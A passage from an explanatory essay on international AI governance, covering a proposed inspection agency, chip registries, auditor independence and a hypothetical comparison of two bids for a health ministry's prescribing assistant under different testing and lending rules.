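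An International AI Agency would then monitor these national systems. It would grow out of the testing institutes' existing cooperation, agree on safeguards, and then try out audits and inspections of data centres. Belfield would back it with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which each advanced chip would have its own identity number in a registry and auditors would randomly check that chips were where their owners claimed. Countries could import the best chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. Belfield expects all this to take years or decades.

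This plan combines a suppliers' group with an inspection body, so it has a serious penalty that most AI agreements lack. But it assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous numbers of advanced chips. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the case for the plan. Chinese developers have stayed within about seven months of American ones despite limits on their chips, which suggests that denying chips may do more to delay a dangerous model than to prevent one.

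Inspectors may also miss sites that a government hasn't declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The IAEA later gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them. An AI agency would face the same problem if it could visit only the data centres a government had declared, though electricity use and chip sales records would help it find others.

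Giving inspectors a copy of a model's weights also creates another place from which thieves could steal them. Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company would probably stop organised cybercriminals. Inspectors could reduce the risk of theft by running their tests inside the developer's building and taking away only the results, but they would then have to check that the developer had given them the right model.

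Private auditors may not be independent, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Credit rating agencies had this conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage investments that later collapsed. Developers could instead pay into a common fund that a regulator would use to hire the auditor. This would probably slow audits and would not fix the shortage of qualified people, but it would make a favourable report more believable.

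Politics may be the largest obstacle. The US government rejects global governance of AI, and China would be unlikely to accept an agency that depended on American control of chips. The World Internet Conference, which wants a framework centred on the UN, criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking that makes countries less willing to cooperate. An agency that could not withhold chips would be easier to create, but it would have little power over a government that refused an inspection. For the next few years, a small body that tests models for countries that request it seems more realistic than one with a right to enter data centres.

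### Two bids for a health ministry

Suppose a health ministry in East Africa wants an assistant that helps doctors prescribe drugs. An American consortium and a Chinese company each offer the assistant, a model and a data centre to run them for $100 million. The American consortium would run a closed model and can deliver six months sooner. The Chinese company would hand over the data centre with a new open-weight model, which it also plans to release to the public. The figures in this example are invented.

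| | American bid | Chinese bid |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous doses per 1,000 prescriptions in Swahili | 12 | 4 |
| Help for a novice making a pathogen | No more than textbooks and a search engine | Real help once someone removes the safeguards |
| Cost of fixing the fault | $2 million and three months | $8 million and three months |

Doctors will use the assistant for a million prescriptions a year, and they catch nine in ten of its dangerous recommendations. So 1,200 patients a year would get a dangerous dose with the American assistant, and 400 would with the Chinese one.

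**With no baseline**, nobody has to measure any of this. The ministry compares prices, loans and delivery dates, and chooses the American company because it can deliver sooner. About 1,200 patients a year get a dangerous dose. The Chinese company loses the contract but releases its model anyway, so people who want help with a pathogen can download it.

**With shared test methods**, both companies publish results from the same tests. The ministry sees the difference in dosing errors and asks the American consortium to fix its assistant. The consortium spends $2 million on better Swahili training and still delivers three months before its rival. Errors fall to 3 per 1,000, and the number of patients harmed falls to 300 a year. The pathogen result is public too, but the ministry isn't buying that model and has no power over its release. The Chinese company releases the model unchanged unless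 bad publicity or its own government stops it.

**When finance is tied to a pass**, the two countries' lenders agree to support only packages that meet two conditions. First, the assistant may recommend a dangerous dose in no more than 5 of every 1,000 prescriptions in each language the hospitals use. Second, the model must not give a novice real help with a pathogen, even after testers have tried to remove any safeguards that users could remove.

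The effect depends on how much the official loan saves the buyer. Suppose the ministry can borrow the $100 million for ten years at 5 percent from an export credit agency or at 8 percent from a commercial bank, and repays it in equal yearly instalments. It would pay $12.95 million a year to the agency or $14.90 million to the bank, a difference of about $19.5 million over the ten years. Both companies therefore have a good reason to fix their products, since a bid without an official loan would look that much more expensive. The Chinese company's fix costs $8 million, which is worth paying if the company has a fair chance of winning or expects to bid for similar contracts elsewhere.

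The lenders' pathogen condition would have to cover every public release of the model. If it covered only the copy in the ministry's data centre, the Chinese company could install a safe version there and release the dangerous one to everybody else.

Suppose only the American lender adopts the conditions. The American consortium still fixes its dosing errors, but a Chinese state bank offers the rival a 5 percent loan with no test, and the pathogen problem remains. If the American fix had taken seven months instead of three, the consortium would also have lost its lead on delivery, and perhaps the contract, by following the rule. The ministry could help by requiring both bidders to pass, whatever their lenders demand. It has an obvious reason to require the test for dosing errors, but it might need encouragement to require the pathogen test, for example from a donor paying part of the bill.

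| Arrangement | Patients given a dangerous dose each year | Does the dangerous open-weight model come out? |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 1,200 | Yes |
| Shared test methods | 300 | Probably |
| Finance tied to a pass, both lenders | 300 | No, if the condition covers all releases and the company wants future loans |
| Finance tied to a pass, American lender only | 300 | Yes |

A year after the sale, the American consortium updates its model, and the errors rise to 9 per 1,000. The lender finds out because the loan contract requires a new test after each major update. But it has already paid out the $100 million, and since the ministry is the borrower, demanding the money back would punish the hospitals for the developer's mistake. A better contract would require the consortium to put up a bond of perhaps $5 million, an arrangement common in construction. The consortium would lose the bond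 if it didn't restore the earlier version or fix the new one within a few days. This works because the consortium runs the model itself. If the ministry had bought the Chinese package, its own staff would decide when to install an update, and they would need to know to wait for the test.
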